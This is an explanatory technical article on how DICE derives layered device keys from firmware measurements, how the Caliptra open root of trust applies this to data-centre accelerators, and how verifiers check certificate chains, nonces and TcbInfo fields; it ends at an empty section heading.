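# DICE layered device identities and the Caliptra open silicon root of trust

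## What is a chip identity for?

A chip identity lets someone check remotely which chip they are connected to and what code it is running. It relies on a secret key inside the chip and on certificates in which the chip's maker vouches for that key. With the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a chip derives such keys from a built-in secret and the code it boots. DICE is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security. Caliptra is an open-source hardware block that gives data-centre chips a DICE identity. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia steer its development, and it is intended for use in chips including accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and other chips built for AI computation).

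Our running example is a data-centre operator that buys accelerators from two makers, A and B. Its security staff rarely enter the building where the machines are kept, so they have to work over the network. They want to know whether each accelerator is genuine and whether it is running firmware the operator has approved.

### Why a serial number does not settle it

Most devices already have a serial number that the maker prints on a label and often writes into flash memory, where software can read it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) explains that a user or a hacker may be able to change the stored number, and that another device can repeat it. A system that checks the number over a network cannot distinguish a copy from the original.

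Printed serial numbers are no more reliable, as a smuggling case in Manhattan illustrates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) summarises an indictment alleging that three men conspired to send servers with export-controlled GPUs to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouse where the real machines were supposed to be. Before a visit by Commerce Department inspectors, one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice.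 Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a co-defendant who co-founded the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and that the company is not a defendant.

The Trusted Computing Group's remedy is to ship every device with its own private key, which nobody can copy or change. The operator can then set the device a task that only the holder of the key can perform. The key itself never travels, so an eavesdropper learns the answer to one question and nothing that helps with the next. Non-working replicas would have failed such a test at once. (A more elaborate fraud could forward the question to the real server in China and send the answer back. A correct answer shows that the key took part, and leaves open where it was.)

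The claim that nobody can copy a chip's identity is an engineering claim, and it can turn out to be false. The *Caliptra* specification, from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware consortium that now hosts the project, lists the properties of an ideal permanent identity. Only the Caliptra block could alter it, and only in its manufacturing state. No outsider could impersonate it, and nobody could clone it onto a second device or extract the private key. The same passage states that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not fully secure these properties.

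### The parts of a cryptographic identity

A *hash* function turns an input of any length, such as a firmware image of many megabytes, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which Caliptra uses in its certificates, produces 384 bits. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrecognisably different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash. When a device hashes code or settings before they take effect, engineers call the result a *measurement*.

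*One-way key derivation* makes a new secret from an old one and some further data: *K*₁ = KDF(*K*₀, *c*), where KDF stands for "key derivation function". The same inputs always yield the same key, so a chip can recompute its keys at every start instead of storing them. A thief who obtains *K*₁ cannot work back to *K*₀. Guessing is also hopeless, because a 256-bit secret has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. For comparison, the Trusted Computing Group gives a rough estimate of 10⁶⁷ atoms in the Milky Way.

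A *key pair* consists of a private key, which stays in the chip, and a public key, which anyone may have. The chip uses the private key to compute a *signature* over a message, and the public key can be used to check the signature but not to produce one. Some schemes need less computation because the chip and the checker share a single secret, but then every checker could impersonate the chip, and the maker may have to generate and safeguard a secret for each device it ships.

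A public key is only a long number, so a signed document called a *certificate* ties it to a name. Under IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, the certificate usually contains the model name, the serial number and the public key. The Trusted Computing Group compares it to a cryptographic version of the plate on the back of the machine. In a *certificate chain*, the key named in each certificate signs the next certificate, down to the key the accelerator answers with.

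The top of the chain is a *certificate authority*, an organisation whose signature the checker has decided in advance to accept. For chip identities, this is normally the chipmaker. The operator therefore needs a root certificate from each of A and B, and has to trust each company to sign only for chips it made.

*ROM*, or read-only memory, holds the first code that the chip runs after power-on. The maker builds this code permanently into the silicon, so neither an attacker nor the maker can change it later, even if the maker finds a bug.

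Every chip of a model has the same ROM, so a secret that differs from chip to chip has to be stored somewhere else. Makers usually store it in *fuses*, bits that they can set once on the finished chip and that nobody can change back.

*Firmware* is the low-level software that the chip loads next, from rewritable memory. Manufacturers update it to add features and fix flaws. An attacker who replaces it with their own version gains control of the hardware below the operating system, where ordinary security software is unlikely to detect them.

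The *root of trust* is the part of the chip that everything else relies on to behave correctly and that nothing beneath it can check. Ideally it would be a little ROM code, a hash function and a well-hidden secret. In practice, as the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges, a processor may need microcode and a working memory controller before it can measure anything, and these then belong to the root too. The contents vary so much between architectures that the group does not try to define what a root of trust must contain.

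### Secure boot and measured boot

A chip starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Under *secure boot*, each stage checks the maker's signature on the next stage's code and does not run it if the signature is missing or wrong. Under *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next stage's code and stores the hash as a record that later code cannot alter, but this does not by itself stop any code from running.

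For that record to be reliable, each stage has to measure the next one before handing over control, because malicious code that is already running could report a false hash. The first stage has to be a root of trust because no earlier stage can measure it.

Suppose maker A signed a firmware version last year and later found a serious flaw in it. The signature is still valid, so unless the chip also keeps a counter that rules out the old version, secure boot will accept it and the operator won't know. With measured boot, the old version's hash appears in the record and the operator can take the accelerator out of service. Maker B might rely on measured boot alone, but then the operator would learn of a forged firmware image only after it had started. Neither mechanism replaces the other, and Caliptra's specification calls for both. Each piece of firmware fetches the next, authenticates it,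 measures it and only then executes it.

A chip's settings need measuring as well as its code. Chips have debug modes that can expose a customer's unencrypted data to whoever runs the machine, so an accelerator with an open debug port is not in an acceptable state, even if its firmware is flawless. The Caliptra specification therefore requires the root of trust to measure such settings. Even with wider coverage, a boot measurement describes the firmware only as it was when loaded. If an attacker later takes over the running code through a bug, the stored hash is still the approved one.

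### Asking the chip

The record reaches the operator through *attestation*, in which the device signs a report of its identity and firmware for another party to check. That party, the *verifier*, is a person's software or an outside service. It compares the signed claims and certificates it receives, called *evidence*, with *reference values*, the known-good measurements that A and B publish for their firmware. Other software may then act on the result, for instance by keeping customers' work off an accelerator that fails the check.

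An exchange with one of A's accelerators might run as follows.

1. The verifier generates a *nonce*, a random number too large to guess, and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator returns its certificates and measurements, with a signature that covers the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the last certificate, follows the chain up to A's root certificate, and compares the measurements with A's reference values and the operator's own list of approved versions.

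An impostor that has copied a real accelerator's certificate fails the signature check because it lacks the private key. One that has made up its own keys and certificates passes the signature check, but its certificate chain does not lead to A. A genuine accelerator with altered firmware passes both checks but fails the measurement check, provided that its root of trust has worked.

The nonce guards against replay. Without it, an attacker could record a good answer, install malicious firmware, and send the recorded answer whenever the verifier asked. Every signature in it would still be authentic. Since the verifier picks a new nonce each time, the recorded answer covers the wrong one. The Trusted Computing Group mentions a certified time stamp as an alternative, but notes that certifying a time source can be complicated.

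A chip has to present its identity and its firmware measurements together. The group observes that the proof is of little value if a compromised accelerator can present the evidence of a healthy one. Conversely, a key that identifies the chip but has no link to its firmware lets the operator identify the chip but not determine what it is doing.

### Every chip with its own root of trust

A and B do not have to do any of this the same way, and historically chipmakers did not. Besides its main processor, a server contains many small computers, including disk controllers, network cards, a management controller and the accelerators. These often come from different suppliers, each with its own root of trust and its own way of checking it. One device might report its measurements as a signed set of registers with a log, another might produce a chain of certificates, and a third might provide no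 evidence at all.

In October 2022 the Open Compute Project, through which large data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, said that the security properties of roots of trust were inconsistent across the industry. To compensate, motherboards carried a separate security chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a newsletter article that draws on conversations with engineers at Caliptra's launch, reports that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell all fitted such chips to servers, while there was no standard for security inside the processors and accelerators themselves. Caliptra's specification warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with access to the board can evade a separate chip's detection with an interposer, a device spliced into the wiring between chips.

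Commercial pressure came from confidential computing, in which cloud customers want their data protected even from the company that runs the servers. Each chip that handles the data must therefore prove its own state, and a certificate for the motherboard is not enough. SemiAnalysis understood that Microsoft and Google were asking for different kinds of root of trust, and AMD, which faced both requests, tried to bring them together. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* quotes AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, as telling reporters that the industry had been heading for "a number of bifurcated solutions". The result was Caliptra, which *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* (Shah, 2022) describes as open source and free to license.

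The burden of this fragmentation is harder to measure. Caliptra's slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, show a server with "RoT A", "RoT B" and "No RoT" among its components and call the variety a massive drain on operations and customer experience, but they give no figure, and the companies behind them were promoting their own remedy. The two-maker case still shows the difficulty. The operator has to maintain two sets of checking software, but missing measurements are a harder problem. If A's root of trust measures the debug settings and B's does not, "approved" means something different for each accelerator, and the operator's software cannot supply the missing measurement.

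### Neither DICE nor Caliptra is a registry

DICE is a method, which the Trusted Computing Group calls a lean tool kit, and any chipmaker can build it into its own design without using Caliptra. Caliptra is a specific hardware block that uses DICE inside a larger chip. Its CHIPS Alliance project page lists a specification, silicon logic, ROM and firmware. Neither one includes a central list of chips. Each maker's certificate authority signs for its own chips, and an owner who wants to know which identities belong in the building has to keep a list of them. The Caliptra specification recommends that makers run an online service that reports whether a chip's permanent identity certificate is still valid, but there is no general Caliptra service that does this for the certificates that chips issue themselves. Even if A and B both adopted Caliptra, neither the operator nor an export inspector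 would have anyone to ask where a given accelerator is.

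## How does DICE derive keys from firmware?

A DICE chip stores one secret, the Unique Device Secret (UDS), and derives all its other DICE secrets from it each time it starts. Each new secret depends on the previous one and on a hash of the code that will run next, so the secrets change when the firmware does.

### From RIoT to DICE

The method comes from Microsoft Research. England, Marochko and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *RIoT* ("Robust Internet-of-Things") for devices in which a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) would be too expensive. A TPM is a security component, often a separate chip, that protects keys and records boot measurements. If software alone manages a device's keys and a bug leaks them, somebody has to install new software and new keys in a physically secure setting, which is expensive for a server and may be impossible for a device in the field. The team wanted a patch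 sent over the network to be enough. They argued that TPMs could benefit too, because a TPM runs complex software that needs its own updates, and a compromised TPM is unlikely to have a second one to help it recover.

The Trusted Computing Group standardized the hardware part of this scheme. Dennis Mattoon, who co-wrote RIoT, chairs the work group for the standard, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE* page. In August 2017, when revision 69 of the draft was open for public comment, Mattoon (2017) told a flash-memory conference that several chip vendors had already made announcements about it. A month later the Trusted Computing Group (2017) released the DICE architecture, mainly for small devices where a TPM might be impractical. Revision 78 of the hardware specification followed in March 2018, and the current text, version 1.0, revision 0.91, dates from August 2024. It has since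 become confusing which scheme came from which, because Microsoft Research's *RIoT Reference Architecture* (2019) describes DICE as the foundation for RIoT.

*Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2023) compares DICE with the TPM. In a computer with a TPM, each boot stage sends the hash of the next stage to the TPM, which combines it with the value in a register that software cannot overwrite or roll back. The TPM later signs the contents of its registers. In a DICE device, each boot stage combines the hash of the next stage with a secret and passes the result on. The keys derived from that result therefore depend on the hashes, and the device has no separate component to record them.

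### From reset to the first derived secret

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets the rules for the start of the chain. It describes DICE as a small engine inside the chip, typically code in ROM, that runs after every reset. DICE measures the First Measured Code (FMC) and produces a secret called the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).

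1. The chip resets, which gives DICE access to the UDS.
2. The root of trust hashes the FMC. It may also hash hardware settings that could affect how the FMC runs.
3. DICE combines the result with the UDS, using a one-way function, to produce the CDI.
4. DICE shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies left in memory.
5. DICE puts the CDI where only the FMC can reach it, and starts the FMC at a fixed address within the code it has just measured.

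If DICE skipped step 4, the FMC could read the UDS and calculate the CDI of any other firmware. Makers can enforce the lock in several ways. They can put the UDS in memory that the chip can read only once per start, or add a switch that software can close but only a reset can open. They can also have the hardware check that the instruction reading the UDS lies within DICE's code, or run DICE on a separate security processor.

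Step 5 would be vulnerable if DICE hashed the firmware in flash memory and the processor then ran it from flash, because an attacker able to tamper with the flash could swap the contents after the hash was taken. *DICE* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having the engine copy the firmware into working memory, check and measure the copy, and run that same copy.

In the 2024 revision, the Trusted Computing Group changed the meaning of FMC from "First Mutable Code" to "First Measured Code", because "mutable" implied that the code had to be updatable. A manufacturer may put the FMC in ROM or fuses, and DICE still measures it. The old name still appears in the abstract on the Trusted Computing Group download page and in Caliptra's documents.

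### Two ways to mix the secret with the measurement

The specification gives two formulas for the CDI:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a secret key. It runs the hash function twice, mixing in the key each time. Here the UDS is the key and the firmware's hash is the message.

The Trusted Computing Group considers HMAC better than a plain hash for protecting the UDS. It rates HMAC's strength in bits as equal to the hash's output length and a plain hash's as about half that, so a 256-bit hash provides 256 bits of security with HMAC and roughly 128 without it. The lower figure reflects collisions, because someone who can choose both inputs needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two with the same hash. A thief with a stolen CDI has a harder task, since they must find one particular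 UDS, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with either formula. HMAC still leaves more margin, and the specification requires a function that preserves the full strength of the UDS. By the group's estimate, a manufacturer using the plain hash with a 256-bit UDS would need a 512-bit output.

Tao and colleagues describe the standard as prescribing HMAC, but the 2024 revision leaves the choice to the manufacturer because it does not affect whether products work together, since no outsider ever calculates a CDI. If one manufacturer used HMAC and another used a plain hash, the data-centre operator's software would not need to handle their devices differently.

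### Protecting the UDS

All of this depends on the UDS, so the specification restricts how makers may choose and use it. An attacker who learns one chip's UDS must learn nothing about another's, and the chance of two chips sharing a value must be negligible. Nothing else in the device may use the UDS as an identity. The UDS must also be long enough for the cryptography built on it, because a key derived from a secret can be no harder to guess than the secret. A 512-bit key made from a 128-bit UDS has 128 bits of strength. In 2016, England and colleagues recommended a UDS of at least 256 bits.

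Only DICE may read the UDS, but the specification does not forbid the manufacturer from knowing it. Depending on how the factory sets the value, the manufacturer or even the owner may have a copy. England and colleagues preferred a chip that generates its own UDS from an internal source of randomness. They wrote that if outside equipment has to generate the value, the manufacturer should keep no record of it.

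Engineers use debug ports to read a chip's memory directly, so a port may be switched on only at reset, or later by software that runs after DICE. While the port is on, any attempt to read the UDS, including one by DICE, must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros. An accelerator that starts in debug mode therefore cannot derive its normal CDI or use its normal identity until someone restarts it with debugging off. If the substitute value is all zeros, every chip of that model will derive the same debug-mode secret from the same firmware, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can calculate it.

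### Repeating the step for later layers

An accelerator loads more than one piece of firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's companion document, *DICE Layering Architecture* (2020), calls the FMC Layer 0, and the code after it is Layer 1, Layer 2 and so on. (The RIoT report starts counting at the ROM, so its layer 1 is DICE's Layer 0.) Each layer does for its successor roughly what DICE did for the FMC. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed set of rules for implementing the standard, uses the current CDI in later steps where the first step used the UDS:

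CDI₀ = KDF(UDS, H(Layer 0))

CDI₁ = KDF(CDI₀, H(Layer 1))

CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, H(Layer 2))

KDF is a one-way key derivation function. CDI₂ depends on the chip and all firmware up to and including Layer 2. A change to any layer also changes every secret above it.

A layer derives a secret for the next layer, signs a certificate for the next layer's key, and clears its own private keys before handing over control. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference apply this pattern to a boot sequence of OVMF (firmware for virtual machines), the GRUB boot loader and the Linux kernel.

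Clearing the old secret is essential. Ozga and colleagues explain why for their own system, which makes the same assumption as DICE. If malicious code finds the secret from before the previous layer measured that code, it can rebuild the chain without its own measurement and hide from the verifier. DICE relies on hardware to hide the UDS, but later layers usually hold their secrets in ordinary memory and have to erase them in software, so a bug in the erasing code breaks the chain at that point.

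England and colleagues call this *temporal protection*. A conventional security processor isolates its keys and will use them on request at any time. In a RIoT device, the most valuable keys exist only briefly during boot, before the complicated, bug-prone software starts. This makes the design cheap, but the device cannot use those keys after boot.

### A toy example

The following calculation is insecure and serves only to show how the secrets depend on one another. Let the secrets be whole numbers from 0 to 100, and let each layer's secret be

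next = (secret² + measurement) mod 101

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. One of A's accelerators has a UDS of 37. The measurement of its Layer 0 firmware is 12 and that of its Layer 1 firmware is 45.

For Layer 0, 37² + 12 = 1,381, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 101. For Layer 1, 68² + 45 = 4,669, which leaves 23. The table repeats the calculation with some changes.

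| Case | UDS | Layer 0 measurement | Layer 1 measurement | Layer 0 secret | Layer 1 secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip and firmware | 37 | 12 | 45 | 68 | 23 |
| Maker patches Layer 0 | 37 | 13 | 45 | 69 | 59 |
| Attacker replaces Layer 0 | 37 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64 |
| Second chip, original firmware | 38 | 12 | 45 | 42 | 92 |
| Debug mode, UDS reads as zero | 0 | 12 | 45 | 12 | 88 |

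The attacker's firmware does not receive 68, even though it runs on the genuine chip, because DICE calculated the secret from that firmware's own measurement. The firmware also cannot read the UDS, which is locked before it starts. To obtain 68, the attacker would need different code with the same measurement as the original, and with a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such code.

The manufacturer's patch changes the secrets too, because DICE does not distinguish a security fix from malware. The Layer 1 secret changes from 23 to 59 even though the Layer 1 firmware is unchanged.

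The RIoT team wanted this side effect. As England and colleagues put it, sending out a patch also re-keys the device. Suppose a bug in the original Layer 0 leaked the secret, 68, to an attacker. After the patch the chip's secret is 69, and with a real one-way function the attacker could not work out the new secret from the old one. With the toy function they could, because the measurement rose by one and so the secret did too. They could also try all 101 possible secrets by hand.

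Until the patch arrives, however, the leak exposes more than one secret. Because firmware measurements are public, anyone who holds 68 can calculate, on their own computer, the Layer 1 secret for any firmware, including 23, the secret for the approved version. The thief can then pose as this accelerator running healthy software. The thief still has 68 after the patch, so England and colleagues add a further step in which whoever checks the device must stop trusting the old configuration.

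The Trusted Computing Group warns of the same danger and advises makers either to erase the CDI immediately after use or to use a DICE Protection Environment (DPE), an interface that uses DICE secrets on the firmware's behalf.

### DeviceID and alias keys

A CDI is of little use to an outsider because, as with any shared secret, an operator who could check it could also impersonate the chip. In the simplest version of RIoT, the manufacturer kept a database of every device's secret and checked them itself. England and colleagues presented this version mainly as a teaching example. Such a database is a single point of attack, and owners could not keep secrets on their devices from the manufacturer.

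The practical version uses the secrets to generate key pairs. In the three-part arrangement of DICE engine, Layer 0 and Layer 1 that Tao and colleagues describe, Layer 0 creates two pairs:

DeviceID key pair = KDF(CDI₀)

Alias key pair = KDF(CDI₀, H(Layer 1))

The *DeviceID* is the chip's long-term identity. It depends on the UDS and Layer 0, so it changes only if Layer 0 changes. In the factory, Layer 0 requests a certificate for the DeviceID public key, and the maker's certificate authority signs the certificate. The *alias key* also depends on the Layer 1 firmware. Layer 0 signs a certificate for the alias key with the DeviceID private key, erases that private key and CDI₀, and passes the alias key pair to Layer 1.

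The operator can now follow the signatures from maker A to the DeviceID and from the DeviceID to the alias key. Two key pairs are necessary because the DeviceID private key is erased during boot, so the accelerator would have to restart before it could use that key to answer a challenge. The alias key remains available while the chip is running. If malware in Layer 1 steals the alias key, the DeviceID is still safe.

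Some designs don't derive the alias key from the CDI. In one of RIoT's schemes, the boot code generates a random key pair for the next layer and signs a certificate containing the public key and the firmware's hash. Only the certificate then links the key to the firmware, whereas a key derived from the CDI and the measurement changes automatically when the firmware changes.

### The price of patching Layer 0

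A routine update to Layer 1 changes the alias key but not the DeviceID. At the next start, Layer 0 signs a certificate for the new alias key without outside help. Data that the old firmware encrypted with its own derived secret becomes unreadable unless the designers provide for it. A later section describes how Caliptra keeps some secrets across updates.

A change to Layer 0 is more serious because it replaces the DeviceID. The maker's certificate still contains the old public key, so the accelerator can no longer prove that it came from A. If the maker kept no copy of the UDS, it cannot predict the new key and so cannot prepare a new certificate in advance. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) points out that the server managing such a device can neither recognise it after the update nor tell whether the update took place. Tao and colleagues warn that issuing new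 certificates to devices in the field may mean recalling the devices or taking them out of service.

To keep a device's identity stable, England and colleagues recommend making Layer 0 so small that it rarely needs a patch and putting everything likely to change above it. A manufacturer can go further and put Layer 0 in ROM, but then it can never fix a bug there. Huber and colleagues tried to remove the problem with DICE++, an extension that lets a device prove that it has applied a particular update and keep its identity afterwards. The Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification leaves the matter to the manufacturer. It notes that some manufacturers may want an identity that changes often, and that linking old CDIs to new ones is outside its scope.

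### When DICE itself can change

DICE measures the FMC, but nothing measures DICE. The specification therefore distinguishes between two kinds of engine.

An *immutable* DICE cannot change after the chip leaves manufacturing, while an *updatable* DICE can change only through a secure process that its manufacturer controls. The Trusted Computing Group permits updates because the DICE in a complex product, such as a server processor, may depend on other components that the manufacturer or a supplier needs to be able to fix.

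These updates should not alter the CDI. This is practical, because the accelerator keeps its certificate when the maker repairs DICE, but it also means that the operator cannot detect the change from the chip's DICE keys. Suppose an attacker obtained maker B's update-signing key and installed a version of DICE that copied the UDS to an outside address. That version could still calculate the CDI correctly, and every certificate and measurement would look the same as before. With an updatable DICE, the operator is therefore also trusting B's update process and the people who run it. The Trusted Computing Group says that these updates "must be inherently trusted", and that the strength of their protection is central to a customer's ability to trust the CDI.

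The immutable kind avoids this exposure, but a flaw in it lasts as long as the chip. The specification does not rank the two kinds.

### Formally verified DICE code

Mistakes at the bottom of the chain are hard to repair, so there is a good case for proving the code correct before it goes into a chip. Tao and colleagues did this with DICE*, the first formally verified implementation of the DICE engine and Layer 0. Their talk cited machine-learning accelerators in the cloud as one motivation.

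Formal verification means writing down precisely what a program should do and having software check a mathematical proof that it does. The proof covers all inputs, while testing tries only some. The team wrote DICE* in Low*, a language designed for such proofs, and translated it automatically into C, the usual language for firmware. They proved four properties of DICE*.

- It follows their formal version of the standard, including the derivation of keys and the creation of certificates.
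- It has no memory errors of the kind that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
- It does not pass secrets such as the UDS directly to its outputs.
- Its sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on the secrets, so an attacker who watches its timing or its use of the cache learns nothing about them.

Much of the work was on certificates. A bug in the certificate code could let an attacker start malicious firmware and have the device issue a certificate for the approved version. The team built a verified library for the parts of the certificate format that DICE needs and took the cryptographic functions from HACL*, an existing verified library.

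DICE*, a formally verified implementation of DICE, was compared with an unverified version handwritten in C in the boot firmware of the STM32H753ZI, a small commercial microcontroller. The verified code had little or no effect on firmware size or boot time, so neither is a good reason to forgo verification, at least on devices of this class.

The paper's proof assumes that the verification tools are correct and that the maker's certificate authority signs only for genuine devices. It covers the generated C code but not its translation into machine instructions, so the team must either trust the compiler or use a verified one. The proof also assumes that the chip-specific parts work correctly, including the boot loader, the drivers and the hardware functions that DICE uses. If makers A and B both adopted DICE*, each would still have to show that its own lock on the UDS works.

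The authors also excluded fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs the chip, for instance with a voltage spike, to make it skip an instruction. They excluded cold-boot attacks, which read out memory after a sudden power cut, as well as attacks that exploit speculative execution, extraction of secrets with an electron microscope, and theft of secrets during manufacture. They considered speculative execution irrelevant to many simple devices, whose processors do not use it, but an operator of large accelerators cannot assume that theirs are so simple. The proof rules out many of the bugs a remote attacker might look for but offers much less protection against someone with physical access to the chip.

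Later verification work covers the DICE Protection Environment (DPE). In slides from 2024, Mihalcea suggested that formal modelling could help fix problems in the DPE standard while it was still being drafted, and asked whether verified code could remain readable and maintainable enough for use in practice. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) extends an earlier verified DPE interface by Ebner and colleagues with code that reads and writes its messages, which use a compact binary format called CBOR. The EverCDDL tool takes a description of the permitted messages, proves that it is unambiguous, and generates verified code to handle them. Firmware often has to interpret messages from untrusted components, so this removes another common source of bugs.

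## How is a DICE identity checked from a distance?

A verifier checks a DICE identity by following a chain of signatures from the chipmaker down to a key inside the chip, and by comparing the firmware measurements in the certificates with known-good values. If the signatures are valid and the measurements match, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip started approved firmware. The check does not show whether the firmware has changed since it started. An attacker who has stolen the right key can also pass the check with altered firmware.

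### One check from start to finish

Suppose the data-centre operator wants to check one of A's accelerators before sending it a customer's job. The accelerator has a DICE engine and two layers of firmware, as in the last section. The check depends on four private keys.

| Private key | Where it is | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| A's root key | At maker A | The certificate for A's factory authority |
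| Factory authority's key | At maker A | The DeviceID certificate, once, in the factory |
| DeviceID key | In Layer 0, only during boot | The alias certificate, which lists Layer 1's measurement |
| Alias key | In Layer 1, while the chip runs | The answer to the verifier's nonce |

1. The verifier sends the accelerator a new nonce.
2. Layer 1 signs an answer that includes the nonce, using the alias key, and returns it with the certificates.
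3. The verifier starts from A's root certificate, which it already has. It checks the signature on the factory authority's certificate and then the one on the DeviceID certificate.
4. If the DeviceID certificate lists a measurement of Layer 0, the verifier compares it with A's reference values.
5. The verifier uses the DeviceID public key to check the alias certificate, and compares the Layer 1 measurement in that certificate with A's reference values.
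6. It uses the alias public key to check the signature over the nonce.

The verifier checks the layers in the order they started. Under version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024), each layer signs the evidence about the next, so trust in any layer depends on all the layers before it. A malicious Layer 0 could sign a false measurement of Layer 1, and the verifier could not detect this from the alias certificate alone.

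Only the answer in step 2 is created during the check. The nonce therefore shows that something with the alias key is answering now, but the measurement dates from the last boot.

If an attacker alters Layer 1 and the accelerator restarts, Layer 0 measures the altered code and signs a certificate containing the wrong hash. The attacker could send last week's certificate instead, which has the right hash. But that certificate contains last week's public key, and the altered firmware has received a private key that doesn't match it. If the attacker alters Layer 0, the DeviceID changes, so the new alias certificate no longer links to the certificate that A signed.

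| Case | Chain to maker A | Measurements | Signature over the nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| Altered Layer 1, new certificate | Passes | Fail | Passes |
| Altered Layer 1, old certificate | Passes | Pass | Fails |
| Altered Layer 0 | Fails | Cannot be trusted | Passes |

In the third case, the attacker fails only for lack of the old private key.

The check works only if the keys and the listed measurements agree, so the Trusted Computing Group requires a device to include in its evidence every value that went into the CDI. If the CDI changes, at least one listed value must change too, and vice versa. Otherwise an accelerator could present a new key with nothing in its certificates to show why it changed.

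Some chips store their key pairs instead of deriving them again at each start. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 requires keys to come from an approved random-bit generator, and a maker may not be able or willing to restart the generator from the same seed every time. Such a chip can create a key pair once and store it encrypted with a second key that depends on the firmware measurements. If the firmware is altered, the chip produces the wrong second key and cannot decrypt the key pair.

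### Inside a DICE certificate

DICE certificates use X.509, the same format as website certificates. X.509 allows extra fields, called extensions, and the Trusted Computing Group has defined several for DICE. The main one is *TcbInfo*. TCB stands for "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that its security depends on. The example values below are invented and describe A's Layer 1 firmware.

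| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vendor | Who made the measurement | Maker A |
| model | The product name that goes with the measurement | Accelerator 1 |
| version | The firmware's revision | 2.4 |
| svn | The security version number, a counter used to refuse firmware with known flaws | 7 |
| layer | The DICE layer | 1 |
| index | A number that separates several items of the same type | 0 |
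| fwids | One or more hashes of firmware or settings, each with the name of its hash algorithm | SHA-384, 5f1c… |
| flags | Conditions that affect security, such as debug mode | debug = 0 |
| vendorInfo | Anything else the maker wants to encode | (absent) |
| type | A machine-readable description of the measurement | Main firmware |
| flagsMask | Which of the flags carry information | debug |

Every field is optional. An accelerator can leave out TcbInfo altogether if it has another way to send the same information.

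One of the nine flags shows that someone can debug the firmware, and another shows that the firmware is recovering from a failure. The other seven are warnings, for instance that the firmware is not configured for normal operation or that an unauthorised update could modify it. One of these, *notRuntimeMeasured*, means that nothing measures the firmware again after it loads.

The mask is easy to overlook. If B's accelerator reports debug = 0 and B supplies no mask, debugging is off, but if B supplies a mask that omits the debug flag, the zero doesn't show whether debugging is off, and the accelerator may well have an open debug port. Checking software that reads the flags and ignores the mask would still approve the accelerator.

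A layer often needs more than one TcbInfo, because it may contain code from several suppliers, or its behaviour may depend on fuses that also need measuring. The *MultiTcbInfo* extension holds a list of TcbInfo structures, one for each measurement. A compressed version stores shared fields, such as the vendor, only once.

The *Ueid* extension contains a Universal Entity ID, a string of bytes that identifies the individual device. The identifier must contribute to the CDI, so changing it also changes the keys, whereas a serial number in flash memory could be changed without affecting them. The identifier also lets anyone who sees the certificate recognise the chip again. The Trusted Computing Group leaves encryption on public networks to the protocol that carries the evidence.

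The Trusted Computing Group recommends that makers mark TcbInfo and MultiTcbInfo as *critical*. Under the X.509 rules, software that doesn't understand a critical extension must reject the certificate, so the operator cannot rely on ordinary web software for this check. Some makers used TcbInfo's identification number for their own formats before the group defined TcbInfo. A verifier has to recognise those makers' certificates by a rule the maker supplies, such as the company name in the issuer field. The group gave these makers a second number to use for TcbInfo itself.

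### The draft of version 1.3

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft of version 1.3 dated 23 July, adds a twelfth field, *IntegrityRegisters*, to TcbInfo. The field holds a list of named or numbered registers, each containing one or more hashes. A chip could use it to report a series of boot events or the updates it has received while running. The names let a verifier match each register to its reference value even if the two lists are in different orders. The chip can also hash the same input with several algorithms.

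This field could make the evidence more current, but only if the chip issues new evidence after an update, because a certificate signed at boot cannot contain a hash of something that happened later.

The draft also removes the description of the roles in an attestation and refers readers to a general document, *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (November 2025). The certificate chain and the rules for TcbInfo, MultiTcbInfo and Ueid are otherwise much the same as in version 1.1. A draft of version 1.2 went out for comment in early 2025, so some of the changes may date from then.

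Version 1.3 does not appear to be final. The Trusted Computing Group closed the comment period on 21 September 2026, and its November list of newest documents did not include a finished version. The draft carries a warning against designing products from it.

### Where the known-good values come from

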